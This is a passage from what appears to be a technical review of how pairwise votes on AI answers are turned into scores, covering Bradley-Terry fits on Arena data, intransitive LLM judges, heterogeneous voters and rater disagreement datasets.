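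Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that whenever there are three or more items, infinitely many combinations of average appeal and correlation produce the same pairwise win probabilities. Asking voters to choose the best of three items determines both, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit of the scale. Someone with only pairwise votes needs outside information about which items resemble each other.

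### Votes between near-copies

Such information is easy to find for language models because developers release them in families. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used it in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* to test the product rule on 1.8 million Arena votes, cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024.

Their hypothesis goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu, who in 1960 gave the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener can compare them on the few details in which they differ, and will often pick the slightly better one. When the listener compares either recording with a different kind of music, the choice depends mostly on taste. The better recording therefore beats the other more often than their results against other music would suggest. Later writers retold the example with a red bus and a blue bus.

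Bakshi and colleagues added one multiplier to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds(i beats j) = k × (s_i − s_j).

For pairs of unrelated models, the multiplier k is 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Versions of one model, different sizes within a generation, and other models from the same lab each have their own k. A value above 1 means the votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. The researchers assigned every pair to a category before looking at the votes, so the votes could not influence the categories. They then dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, which left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. They fitted the scores and multipliers together.

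| Relation | Example | Pairs in 2024 data | k in 2024 data (95% interval) | k in 2025 data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) |
| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) |
| Other models from one lab | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |

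A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win probability of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against the same other models imply 60.3%. The standard error of the direct result is only about half a percentage point.

The researchers also checked the product rule without fitting any scores. For each pair of models with at least three opponents in common, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by the results against those opponents. If odds multiply, a line through the points should have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, but 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for models from the same lab. The product rule holds well on average for unrelated models, which account for about 89% of the votes.

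Thurstone's model offers an explanation for the multipliers. If a voter reacts to two versions in similar ways, the shared part of the reaction cancels when the voter compares them. Less noise remains in the comparison, so the same difference in quality produces a more decisive vote. If reactions to unrelated models are uncorrelated and reactions to a related pair have correlation ρ, the multiplier is

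k = 1 / √(1 − ρ).

A multiplier of 1.37 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Limited attention alone would have the opposite effect. If voters overlooked the small differences between near-copies, their votes would be closer to even than the scores imply.

Voters declared more ties between related models, in 44% of votes on versions and 43% on sizes, than between unrelated models (35%). So near-copies tend to get either a tie or a clear decision, and the size of the effect depends on how the analysis handles ties. The multipliers were 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13 when the researchers modelled ties as a separate outcome, and 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06 when they counted ties as half wins.

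The timing of votes probably doesn't explain this pattern, even though Arena often shows a new model against its predecessor soon after release. Giving every model a separate score for each week barely changed the multipliers, and unrelated models that arrived within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. Similarity between the answers did predict decisive votes, and in both years similar wording or formatting was a better predictor than similar meaning. After accounting for similar wording, the family labels added little in the 2025 data but still helped in 2024.

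The 2025 data came from a later Arena release with 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. All three multipliers were again above 1, but each interval in the table reaches 1 or comes very close to it. With a lower cutoff of 30 votes per pair, the three multipliers together differed significantly from the Bradley-Terry prediction (p = 0.004). The new data support the original finding but don't show precisely how large the effect is.

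### What the misfit changes

Correcting for family relations between models hardly affects Arena's leaderboard. Models moved by 2.2 Elo points on average, and none moved by more than 8. No two related models swapped places.

The error matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues had set aside for testing, Bradley-Terry scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero. The company can avoid this error by collecting votes that compare the two versions directly. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes comparing the versions with other models left an error of about 2.5 points, and adding more of them didn't help because the error came from the scores themselves.

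The researchers also tested more flexible models on unseen votes, including a general preference model that can represent cycles. They measured log loss, the kind of loss that reward models minimise, in thousandths of a nat. The Bradley-Terry model's loss was about 1,050. The flexible models lowered this by at most 0.2 overall, and they did worse on pairs of language models that were missing from the training data. A six-parameter correction for family relations lowered the loss by about 1, almost entirely by predicting ties better.

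If many language models in Arena formed strong cycles, a statistical model able to represent those cycles should have predicted new votes noticeably better. It gained almost nothing, which is the best evidence here that strong cycles between whole language models are rare. This is weaker evidence about small departures from the product rule, because log loss changes very little when votes are nearly even. For two language models whose scores differ by 0.5, correcting a 10% error in the log-odds reduces the loss by only about 0.0003 nats. The researchers also applied multipliers learned from the 2024 votes to the 2025 release, and the gain in predicting the winner was too small to distinguish from zero.

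### From scores for models to scores for answers

These results concern scores for whole language models, not for answers to a prompt. This matters because votes pooled over prompts can violate the product rule even when the votes on each prompt satisfy it exactly.

Suppose S and S′ are two versions of a model, and T is an unrelated one. S scores 0.5 higher than S′ on every prompt, so it gets 62% of the votes against S′. S′ scores 2 higher than T on half the prompts, perhaps those about coding, and 2 lower on the rest, so it gets 50% of the votes against T overall. S gets 92% against T on the coding prompts and 18% on the others, or 55% overall. The pooled results against T imply that S should get 55% of the votes against S′, but it actually gets 62%. The pooled votes would thus show a near-copy effect, even though a reward model could fit the votes on each prompt perfectly.

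Bakshi and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they gave each model separate scores for 20 prompt topics. The multipliers remained, but prompts within a topic can still differ a great deal. Second, they had four language models judge two or three answers to each of 200 prompts and choose one. If near-copies compete mainly with each other, adding a near-copy of one answer should take more votes from that answer than from an unrelated one.

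The judges behaved this way when the researchers pooled their choices over prompts. Adding a near-copy raised the log-odds of the outsider over the original by 0.10 more than adding an unrelated answer of similar strength did (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within prompts, the effect was only 0.03 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.09), though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Differences between prompts probably explain part of the pooled result, but perhaps not all of it.

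This matters for reward models because developers often collect votes on two answers sampled from the same policy, which are about as closely related as answers can be. If votes on such pairs are unusually decisive, a reward model fitted with the ordinary loss will misjudge some of the gaps in reward. Bakshi and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their test of it was inconclusive. In 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, they estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for two summaries from the same policy, but the estimate fell to 1.02, with an interval that included 1, in the part of the data used to train reward models. Votes on more similar summaries were also less decisive, the reverse of the pattern on Arena.

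### Counting violated triples

Another approach is to check a ranking against the votes on three language models at a time. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) did this in *Ranking Unraveled* with 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models. They looked for chains in which one model won most of its votes against a second, and the second won most of its votes against a third, then counted how often a ranking method placed the three in that order. The Bradley-Terry ranking did so for 77.29% of the chains and the Elo ranking for 68.24%. On SLAM, a smaller dataset with 2,858 votes on 11 models, the Bradley-Terry figure was 56.67%.

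The Arena figure measures how well the votes agree with one ranking, so the other 22.71% of the chains are not necessarily cycles. The four methods tested preserved anywhere from 51% to 77% of the chains, even though the number of cycles in the votes was the same for each method. A Bradley-Terry ranking can also contradict a majority when there is no cycle, as in the earlier example where B ranked above A although 60% of voters preferred A.

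The figure does limit the number of cycles. A cycle of three models contains three chains (A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B), and a ranking can preserve at most one of them, so every cycle adds at least two failures. If the count included every chain, at most about 15% of the trios with a chain could be cycles, and there might be none.

Some of the failures must also come from noise, because SLAM averages about 52 votes per pair, which is too few to establish the majority when two models are close. Daynauth and colleagues applied a standard test of consistency to both datasets and found no statistically significant inconsistencies.

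### Cycles in language models' judgments

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that language models now often replace human labelers, both in producing preference data for training and in evaluating finished models. Cycles in a model's votes are also easier to measure than cycles in people's votes, because a researcher can have the same model compare every pair of answers to a prompt, in both orders and as often as necessary.

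In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models judge answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. They chose four trios of language models, with large or small differences in quality between adjacent models, and counted how often a judge's preferences among the three answers to an instruction violated transitivity.

| Difference between best and middle model | Difference between middle and worst model | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
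|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that picked at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than random choice. The likely reason is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three preferences when the answers swapped places. Xu and colleagues averaged each judgment over both orders, which cancels much of the bias, but if most judgments depend on position, the averages contain little information about the answers.

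GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer cycles, and it produced the most when the three models were close in quality. Position bias contributed too, and averaging over both orders reduced the violations by 17% to 44% compared with choosing the order at random. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where all three of its preferences stayed the same in both orders, so position bias can't be the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles.

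Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences between 20 language models over all the instructions, which removed every cycle of three models. Smaller departures from the product rule remained. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus with 68%. Under the product rule, GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also beat Claude 3 Opus with 68%, but it got 72%.

A leaderboard can be free of cycles even if a judge's preferences on single prompts often form them, because cycles on different prompts can run in different directions and cancel out. The near absence of cycles between whole models on Arena is therefore weak evidence of how often cycles occur among answers to one prompt, which are what a reward model has to score.

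Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three language models to compare answers from *LFQA-HP-1M*, a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions. They used questions with at least three answers, repeated each comparison three times and took the majority verdict. The rate of transitivity violations was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

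These percentages may not be comparable with the ones in the table. Jahan and colleagues treat a trio as untestable if the first two comparisons already settle which answer is best, because the third comparison then can't create a cycle. If they left these trios out of the total, a judge that picked at random would have a violation rate of 33%, not 25%, because a quarter of its trios would be excluded. In that case, and if the answers came in random order, 4.7% would correspond to cycles in about 3.2% of all trios, and 15.3% to about 10.7%.

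All five judges are also well behind the best models of late 2026. GPT-4-Turbo did much better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so newer judges could have even lower rates, but these studies can't show how much lower.

Comparing answers side by side may itself make judges less consistent, because they notice differences in style that would hardly affect separate ratings. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they rated each answer separately. Separate ratings can't form a cycle, since each answer has one number. But they make it harder to tell similar answers apart, and judges gave both answers the same rating in most pairs that the researchers had designed to be equal in quality.

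### Human votes on answers to one prompt

The best-known cyclic test set for reward models doesn't show how common cycles are in people's preferences. Its makers started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They picked trios of answers to the same prompt that form a cycle if the criterion changes from one pair to the next. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on instruction following. They then labelled each pair by the criterion that completed the cycle.

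No voter expressed these three preferences, and anyone who judged all three pairs by the same criterion, or by the average of the four ratings, would have produced no cycle. The makers of the test set kept only the trios that form a cycle. A single score can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, or 67%. Reward models fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss predicted between 50% and 63% of the labels correctly, a result that follows almost entirely from this selection. The test set is still useful for checking whether a model can represent a cycle.

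None of the studies in this section directly counts cycles in people's votes on several answers to one prompt, and the usual datasets are poorly suited to doing so. Sun and colleagues point out that reward-model data typically include only one comparison per answer, so they never contain all three pairs of a trio. LFQA-HP-1M is larger, with 1.3 million human preferences, but nearly all of them come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. These preferences can't form a cycle because they come from a single number for each comment. The same is true of PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated up to four chatbot answers on a slider.

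The summarisation data are more promising because they average about eight comparisons per post, so some posts may have complete trios. But Bakshi and colleagues used them to estimate how decisive votes are, not to count cycles. Even with complete trios, establishing a cycle would take many more votes than developers usually collect. With 100 votes on a pair, a 60% majority is only about two standard errors above an even split, so establishing one cycle of that strength would take roughly 300 votes on a single prompt, 100 for each pair of its three answers.

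## Voters who want different things: what one score averages

A single score can misrepresent voters who want different things, even when their votes contain no cycles. Pooling their votes always produces some kind of average, but it usually differs from the average value these voters place on each answer.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a vote but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". The most obvious example is who voted. If a developer merges votes on helpfulness with votes on harmlessness, the instruction each labeler followed is another. A voter may also use information that the model isn't given, such as the date, or make a mistake. Thurstone's noisy reactions are a special case, in which the hidden context is a fresh random error for each answer.

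The utility u(a, z) of answer a in hidden context z is how much the answer is worth to a given voter on a given occasion. The voter picks the answer with the higher utility, so an answer's win probability against another is the share of contexts in which its utility is higher. The average utility of an answer is the mean of u(a, z) over all contexts. The hidden context z is not an input to the reward model, so the model gives an answer the same score in every context.

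Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that uses its customers' votes to train a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but it harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

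### What pooling does to the gaps

Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading the advice and 20% gain 10. The advice raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But an answer with the advice wins only 20% of the votes against one without it, so its fitted score relative to the other answer is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The score would be the same if the low-income students each gained 1,000 units, because each would still have one vote.

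When voters make random errors, their votes partly reflect how strong their preferences are, because people with weak preferences vote less consistently. If each user instead votes with Bradley-Terry probabilities, high-income users choose the advice 27% of the time and low-income users almost always choose it. The advice then wins 42% of the votes and scores −0.34. A larger gain for low-income users would barely raise that share, because nearly all their votes already go to the advice.

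Disagreement also shrinks the gaps between scores. Take two groups of equal size that each follow the Bradley-Terry model. One group scores answer A above answer B by 3, and the other scores A below B by 1, so the average gap is 1. The first group chooses A 95% of the time and the second 27% of the time, which gives A 61% of the pooled votes. One set of scores fitted to those votes puts A ahead by only 0.45. The logistic curve flattens at high win probabilities, so the first group's strong preference counts for less in A's vote share than in the average gap.

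With two equal groups and two answers, the fit ranks the answer with the higher average reward first, because A wins most of the votes exactly when the group that prefers A has the larger gap between its rewards. With three answers, the fit can rank the wrong one first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one group assigns answers X, Y and Z rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns them 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average, 5, against 4.5 for X. The fit ranks Y first if Z makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison, but ranks X first if Z makes up 4%, even with unlimited votes.

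Pooling can break the product rule even if everyone agrees on the order. Suppose all voters rank A above B above C and each follows the Bradley-Terry model, but half have a gap of 1 between neighbouring answers and half have a gap of 3:

| Pair | Voters with small gaps | Voters with large gaps | Pooled share | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 95% | 84% | 1.67 |
| B over C | 73% | 95% | 84% | 1.67 |
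| A over C | 88% | 99.8% | 94% | 2.74 |

Under the product rule, the log-odds for A over C should be 1.67 + 1.67 = 3.34, which corresponds to 97%. If every pair is equally common, the fitted gap is about 1.55 per step, compared with 2 for the average voter. The fitted scores rank the answers correctly, but a developer who tested the product rule on these votes would find a violation, even though no voter has cyclic preferences and no two voters disagree about which answer is better.

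### When the order matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks answers by average utility if each answer's utility is its average plus a random term from hidden context, and these terms are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. The proof also assumes that every pair is equally common and that small differences in average utility affect the votes. Under these assumptions, an answer with a higher average utility beats any given rival at least as often as an answer with a lower average does, so it has a higher Borda count and therefore a higher score.

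The condition holds for voters who err at random, but it fails when some answers divide people more than others, as the Pell Grant advice does, or when a voter's reactions to different answers are correlated.

When the condition fails, the fit can rank answers in the wrong order even if most voters prefer the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. In the paper's example, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and answer C is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A beats B and C with 60% of the vote each, and B beats C with 90%. But B's average win probability is 65% and A's is 60%, so the fit ranks B first, even though A has the higher average utility and wins a majority vote against B.

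Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a formula that explains the difference between the two averages:

Borda count of a = average over z of F_z(u(a, z)).

Here F_z(u) is a rank from 0 to 1, equal to the share of all answers worth less than u to a voter in context z, with ties counting half. (The formula compares the answer with itself too, which doesn't affect the order.) Average utility has the same form without F_z, so the fit replaces each voter's utilities with ranks before averaging them. If most answers are worth about the same to a voter and a few are much better or worse, the ranks compress those extremes.

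An example from Shirali and colleagues shows the effect. Three equal groups choose between summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Utility to group 1 | Utility to group 2 | Utility to group 3 | Average utility | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.44 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest average rank. If voters never err, it wins two thirds of the vote against either alternative. If they follow the Bradley-Terry model, it wins only 50.3%, because the groups with strong preferences vote more consistently than the others.

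More noise can even correct the order. In the earlier example with rewards of 6, 1 and 4, sampling all three answers equally ranks the first answer highest. Shirali and colleagues find that making voters noisier, by halving every gap inside the logistic function, moves the second answer ahead of the first, in agreement with the averages. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps, so averaging vote shares is almost the same as averaging gaps. Adding noise isn't a practical remedy, because noisier votes carry less information and developers would need many more of them.

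### Why votes cannot reveal the average

Votes alone can't always show which answer has the higher average value, so a better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two answers and two equal groups. Answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B. Any algorithm that works from the votes must return the same scores for both populations, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

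The voters in this proof never err. Errors carry some information about how strongly people prefer an answer, but not enough to recover the average preference from the pooled vote. Suppose 20% of people choose A over B 99% of the time, and the other 80% choose B 62% of the time. The pooled vote is almost even. The Bradley-Terry score gap is 4.6 in A's favour for the minority and 0.5 in B's favour for the majority, so A leads by about 0.5 on average. Swapping the labels A and B produces a population with nearly the same pooled vote and the opposite average.

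Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any model in which the win probability changes continuously with the reward gap. One of their proofs starts with a population that has a clear order by average reward. It multiplies everyone's rewards by 100, then adds indifferent voters until the original voters make up 1% of the population. The average rewards stay the same, but at least 99% of the votes are coin flips. A larger multiplier, with more indifferent voters to match, can bring the votes as close to even as one likes, so no fixed number of votes is enough to reveal the order.

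### Telling kinds of disagreement apart

Votes also hide why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study what developers can learn when each vote is anonymous and voters must choose one of the two answers. The votes on a pair then reveal its win probability and nothing else. A 50–50 split could come from any of these populations:

| Population | Two different voters disagree | One voter disagrees with their own earlier vote | Voters choose "no preference" if allowed |
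|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference that varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so all flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer might respond to these populations by collecting more votes, personalising the chatbot, or having it ask the user a question first, but can't tell from anonymous forced choices which of these is appropriate. Uneven splits can be ambiguous too. If A wins 70% of the votes, up to 60% of voters might have no preference and choose at random, with half of them picking A.

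Asking the same person twice separates lasting disagreement from noise. If p is a voter's own probability of choosing A, then

(disagreement between different voters) − (disagreement of voters with themselves) = 2 × the variance of p across voters.

The variance is zero if all voters are alike. On a pair that splits 73–27, two voters disagree 39% of the time. If people also reverse their own votes 39% of the time when they judge the same pair again, all the disagreement is noise, and if they never do, all of it comes from lasting differences between voters. Repeated votes can't distinguish coin flips from other noise, but letting voters say they have no preference identifies them.

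The equation assumes that, given a voter's preferences, their second choice is independent of their first. Someone who remembers their first vote may repeat it for consistency, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement. Precision on a single pair also takes many votes. When the true values are only 0.1 from the thresholds, the guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires about 15,000 repeated votes to choose the right response with 95% confidence. But a developer who only wants to know how much of the disagreement in a dataset is lasting can average the equation over many pairs, with one repeated vote on each.

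Repeating a vote on one pair still doesn't show which preferences across pairs belong to the same voters. As with the leaderboard users described earlier, populations with different favourites can produce the same vote shares. Suppose half the voters in one population rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations.

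*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows more generally that pairwise comparisons can't identify the mix of voter types, and that identifying it takes rankings of three or more answers. In the example, one ranking from each voter is enough to tell the two populations apart, even if the rankings are anonymous. Two linked votes from each person would also work, because in the first population everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second everyone who prefers A to B prefers C to B. But a few linked votes show only how some preferences go together, not the full mix of types.

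This also limits which voting rules a developer can apply. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count is the only rule awarding points by place in each voter's ranking that can be computed from pairwise vote shares. Choosing the answer with the most first places, for example, requires the rankings themselves. A developer can compute majority winners from pairwise shares, but not with the standard loss.

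A developer can't tell from rankings alone how strongly voters prefer one answer to another. In the proof with B worth 3 or −1 in one population and 1 or −3 in the other, everyone has already ranked both answers. To infer strength of preference from any set of choices, a developer has to assume something about how that strength affects voters' errors.

### How much developers need to know about voters

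Shirali and colleagues make that assumption. They divide people into types, each of which follows the Bradley-Terry model with its own rewards, and ask what a developer needs in order to train one policy on the average reward.

They choose the average partly because of the undetermined offsets discussed earlier. Each type's rewards have their own arbitrary zero, and the best policy shouldn't depend on it. Suppose one type gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0, while another gives A 0 and B 1. A developer who wants to help whichever type is worse off would compare the lower reward for each answer, which is 0 for both. Adding 10 to both of the second type's rewards changes no votes, but the lower rewards become 2 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. Adding 10 to the first type's rewards instead makes B win. Either change raises both answers' averages by 5, so the answers stay in the same order.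 Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards have this property. Developers could use other rules by fixing the zeros with a reference answer, but then the result would depend on which answer they chose.

Anonymous votes can't reveal the average, so the developer needs to know something about the voters. The least demanding option is to record which votes came from the same person. Two votes per person are enough to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, and this allows a correction to the usual formula:

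pooled vote share ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × v,

where m is the average gap, v is its variance across types and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. When m is positive, σ″ is negative, so disagreement lowers the predicted share. The ordinary loss leaves out the second term and therefore underestimates m.

The correction works well for mild disagreement. If two equal groups have gaps of 1.5 and 0.5, the true pooled share is 72.0%. The ordinary formula, applied to the average gap of 1, gives 73.1%, and the corrected one gives 72.0%. For the groups with gaps of 3 and −1, the true share is 61%. The ordinary formula gives 73%, and the corrected one gives 55%, which is too low but has half the error.

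At the other extreme, suppose the developer has a vote from every type on every pair. There is then a loss that recovers the average exactly, and it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. When n types of equal size vote independently,

odds that a unanimous vote favours A = exp(n × average gap).

For gaps of 3 and −1, both groups choose A 25.6% of the time and both choose B 3.5% of the time. The odds are 7.4 to 1, and their logarithm is 2. Dividing by the number of groups gives 1, the true average gap. But this method discards the 71% of pairs on which the groups disagree. With ten groups, each evenly split, it would discard 99.8%.

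Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for methods like DPO that train the policy directly on votes. With more than three types of voter, training with such a loss reliably produces the best policy only if the loss leaves out every pair on which the types disagree. The proof covers losses that depend on the two answers only through their probabilities under the trained and starting policies. A developer who knows each voter's type can avoid this by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards. This uses all the votes and doesn't require voters of every type to vote on every pair, but it means training and storing several models.

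### Voting strategically

Under Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by voting against their own opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models inherit this problem.

In the earlier example, 60% of voters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The fit ranks B first, with an average win probability of 70% against A's 60%, largely because A's supporters honestly vote for B over C. If more than a third of them vote for C over B instead, B's average falls below 60% and A moves into first place, even if they all still vote honestly on A. If all of A's supporters switch, A still averages 60%, C gets 50% and B gets 40%.

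Most paid labelers have little reason to do this and don't know which other answers are in the data. The risk is greater when the public can vote, or when an organised group wants to influence how a chatbot treats a subject. Changing the voting rule wouldn't eliminate the risk, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under any deterministic rule that can choose among three or more options, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, unless one voter decides every result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting rules and other collective decisions learned from data, lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

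Asking people how strongly they feel gives them an even simpler incentive to misreport, because they can exaggerate more than a vote allows. In the Pell Grant example, the advice averages +1.2 if everyone reports honestly, but −6 if high-income users report a loss of 10 instead of 1.

### Is one vote each the fairer rule?

There is a reasonable defence of pooling. Elections count each vote equally however strongly the voter feels, and many people consider that fair. Perhaps a reward model should do the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A higher average also isn't always more attractive. In the summary example, a short summary is worth 4 to one group and nothing to the other two, while a medium one is worth something to everyone.

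The alternative average that Shirali and colleagues aim for also has a problem, because it measures each person's rewards in units of that person's own errors. If two people have equally strong but opposite preferences, the one who votes more consistently will have a larger estimated reward gap, so the average favours that person's choice. In the experiment on judging angles that Xing analysed, the most consistent participant had a β six times that of the least consistent. If voters on chatbot answers differ as much, the average could give careful people several times the influence of careless ones, largely regardless of how much an answer matters to each.

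These are good reasons not to treat average reward as the obviously correct target. They are weaker as a defence of the Bradley-Terry fit, because the fit doesn't always follow the majority. When 60% of people valued A at 10, A beat both rivals in a direct vote and had the highest average utility, but the fit still scored B above A. Counting each vote equally also doesn't give people equal influence if some groups cast more votes. In the Pell Grant example, high-income users outnumber low-income ones four to one because of who the company's customers are, not because anyone decided how much each group should count.

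The comparison with elections is also limited because an election usually has to produce one result for everyone, whereas a chatbot can mention the Pell Grant to a student who is worried about money and leave it out for one who isn't. When the prompt contains that information, the reward model can learn different scores for the two cases, so the majority doesn't have to outvote the minority. The choice of rule matters most when the prompt doesn't show what the user needs, or when a company wants the same behaviour for everyone, as it might for safety. Shirali and colleagues regard that choice as a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might deliberately give more weight to disadvantaged people. To do that, the policymaker would need to know which votes came from them.

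## Evidence on disagreement among people who rate AI answers

Most public preference datasets contain either one vote on each pair of answers or a single verdict combined from several votes, so they don't show how often people disagree. Researchers can measure that only if they have several people's separate votes on the same pair. They also need some people to judge the same pair twice, so that they can estimate how much of the disagreement is error.

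### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously been available only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as split if raters favoured different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, raters split on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

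A split doesn't prove that people wanted different things. Even if all four MultiPref raters truly preferred the same answer in every pair, an error rate of about 12% per vote would split them on 39% of pairs. (The comparison is rough, because raters could also declare a tie.)

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the split pairs and sorted the likely sources of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several sources, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

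| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
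| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that individual taste causes most disagreement, and that more than 75% of it involves factors such as length, technical level or an unclear prompt. The categories make this plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and didn't ask the raters. They also labelled only the pairs on which raters disagreed. Answers often differ in length when raters agree, too, so the 38% doesn't show how many of those disagreements length caused.

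### Asking the same person again

Repeated votes provide more direct evidence of error, but very few exist. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model had written one answer with access to facts about the participant and the other without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer for 51 of the pairs (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

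With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and probably more because only ten people took part. If every change came from a mistake and all votes were equally prone to error, people would be wrong on about 20% of votes, since two votes on the same pair would then differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. That error rate is more than enough to produce the splits in MultiPref. But these pairs may have been unusually hard to judge, and someone who switched to "about the same" also counted as changing.

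The equation in the previous section can't separate error from lasting disagreement here, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and no two people judged the same pair.

In another small sample, from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a scale up to 5. When they saw pairs again after a delay, they gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24. These ratings were not preferences, but they suggest that some inconsistency is normal even when the question is fairly simple.

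### Ratings without a preference behind them

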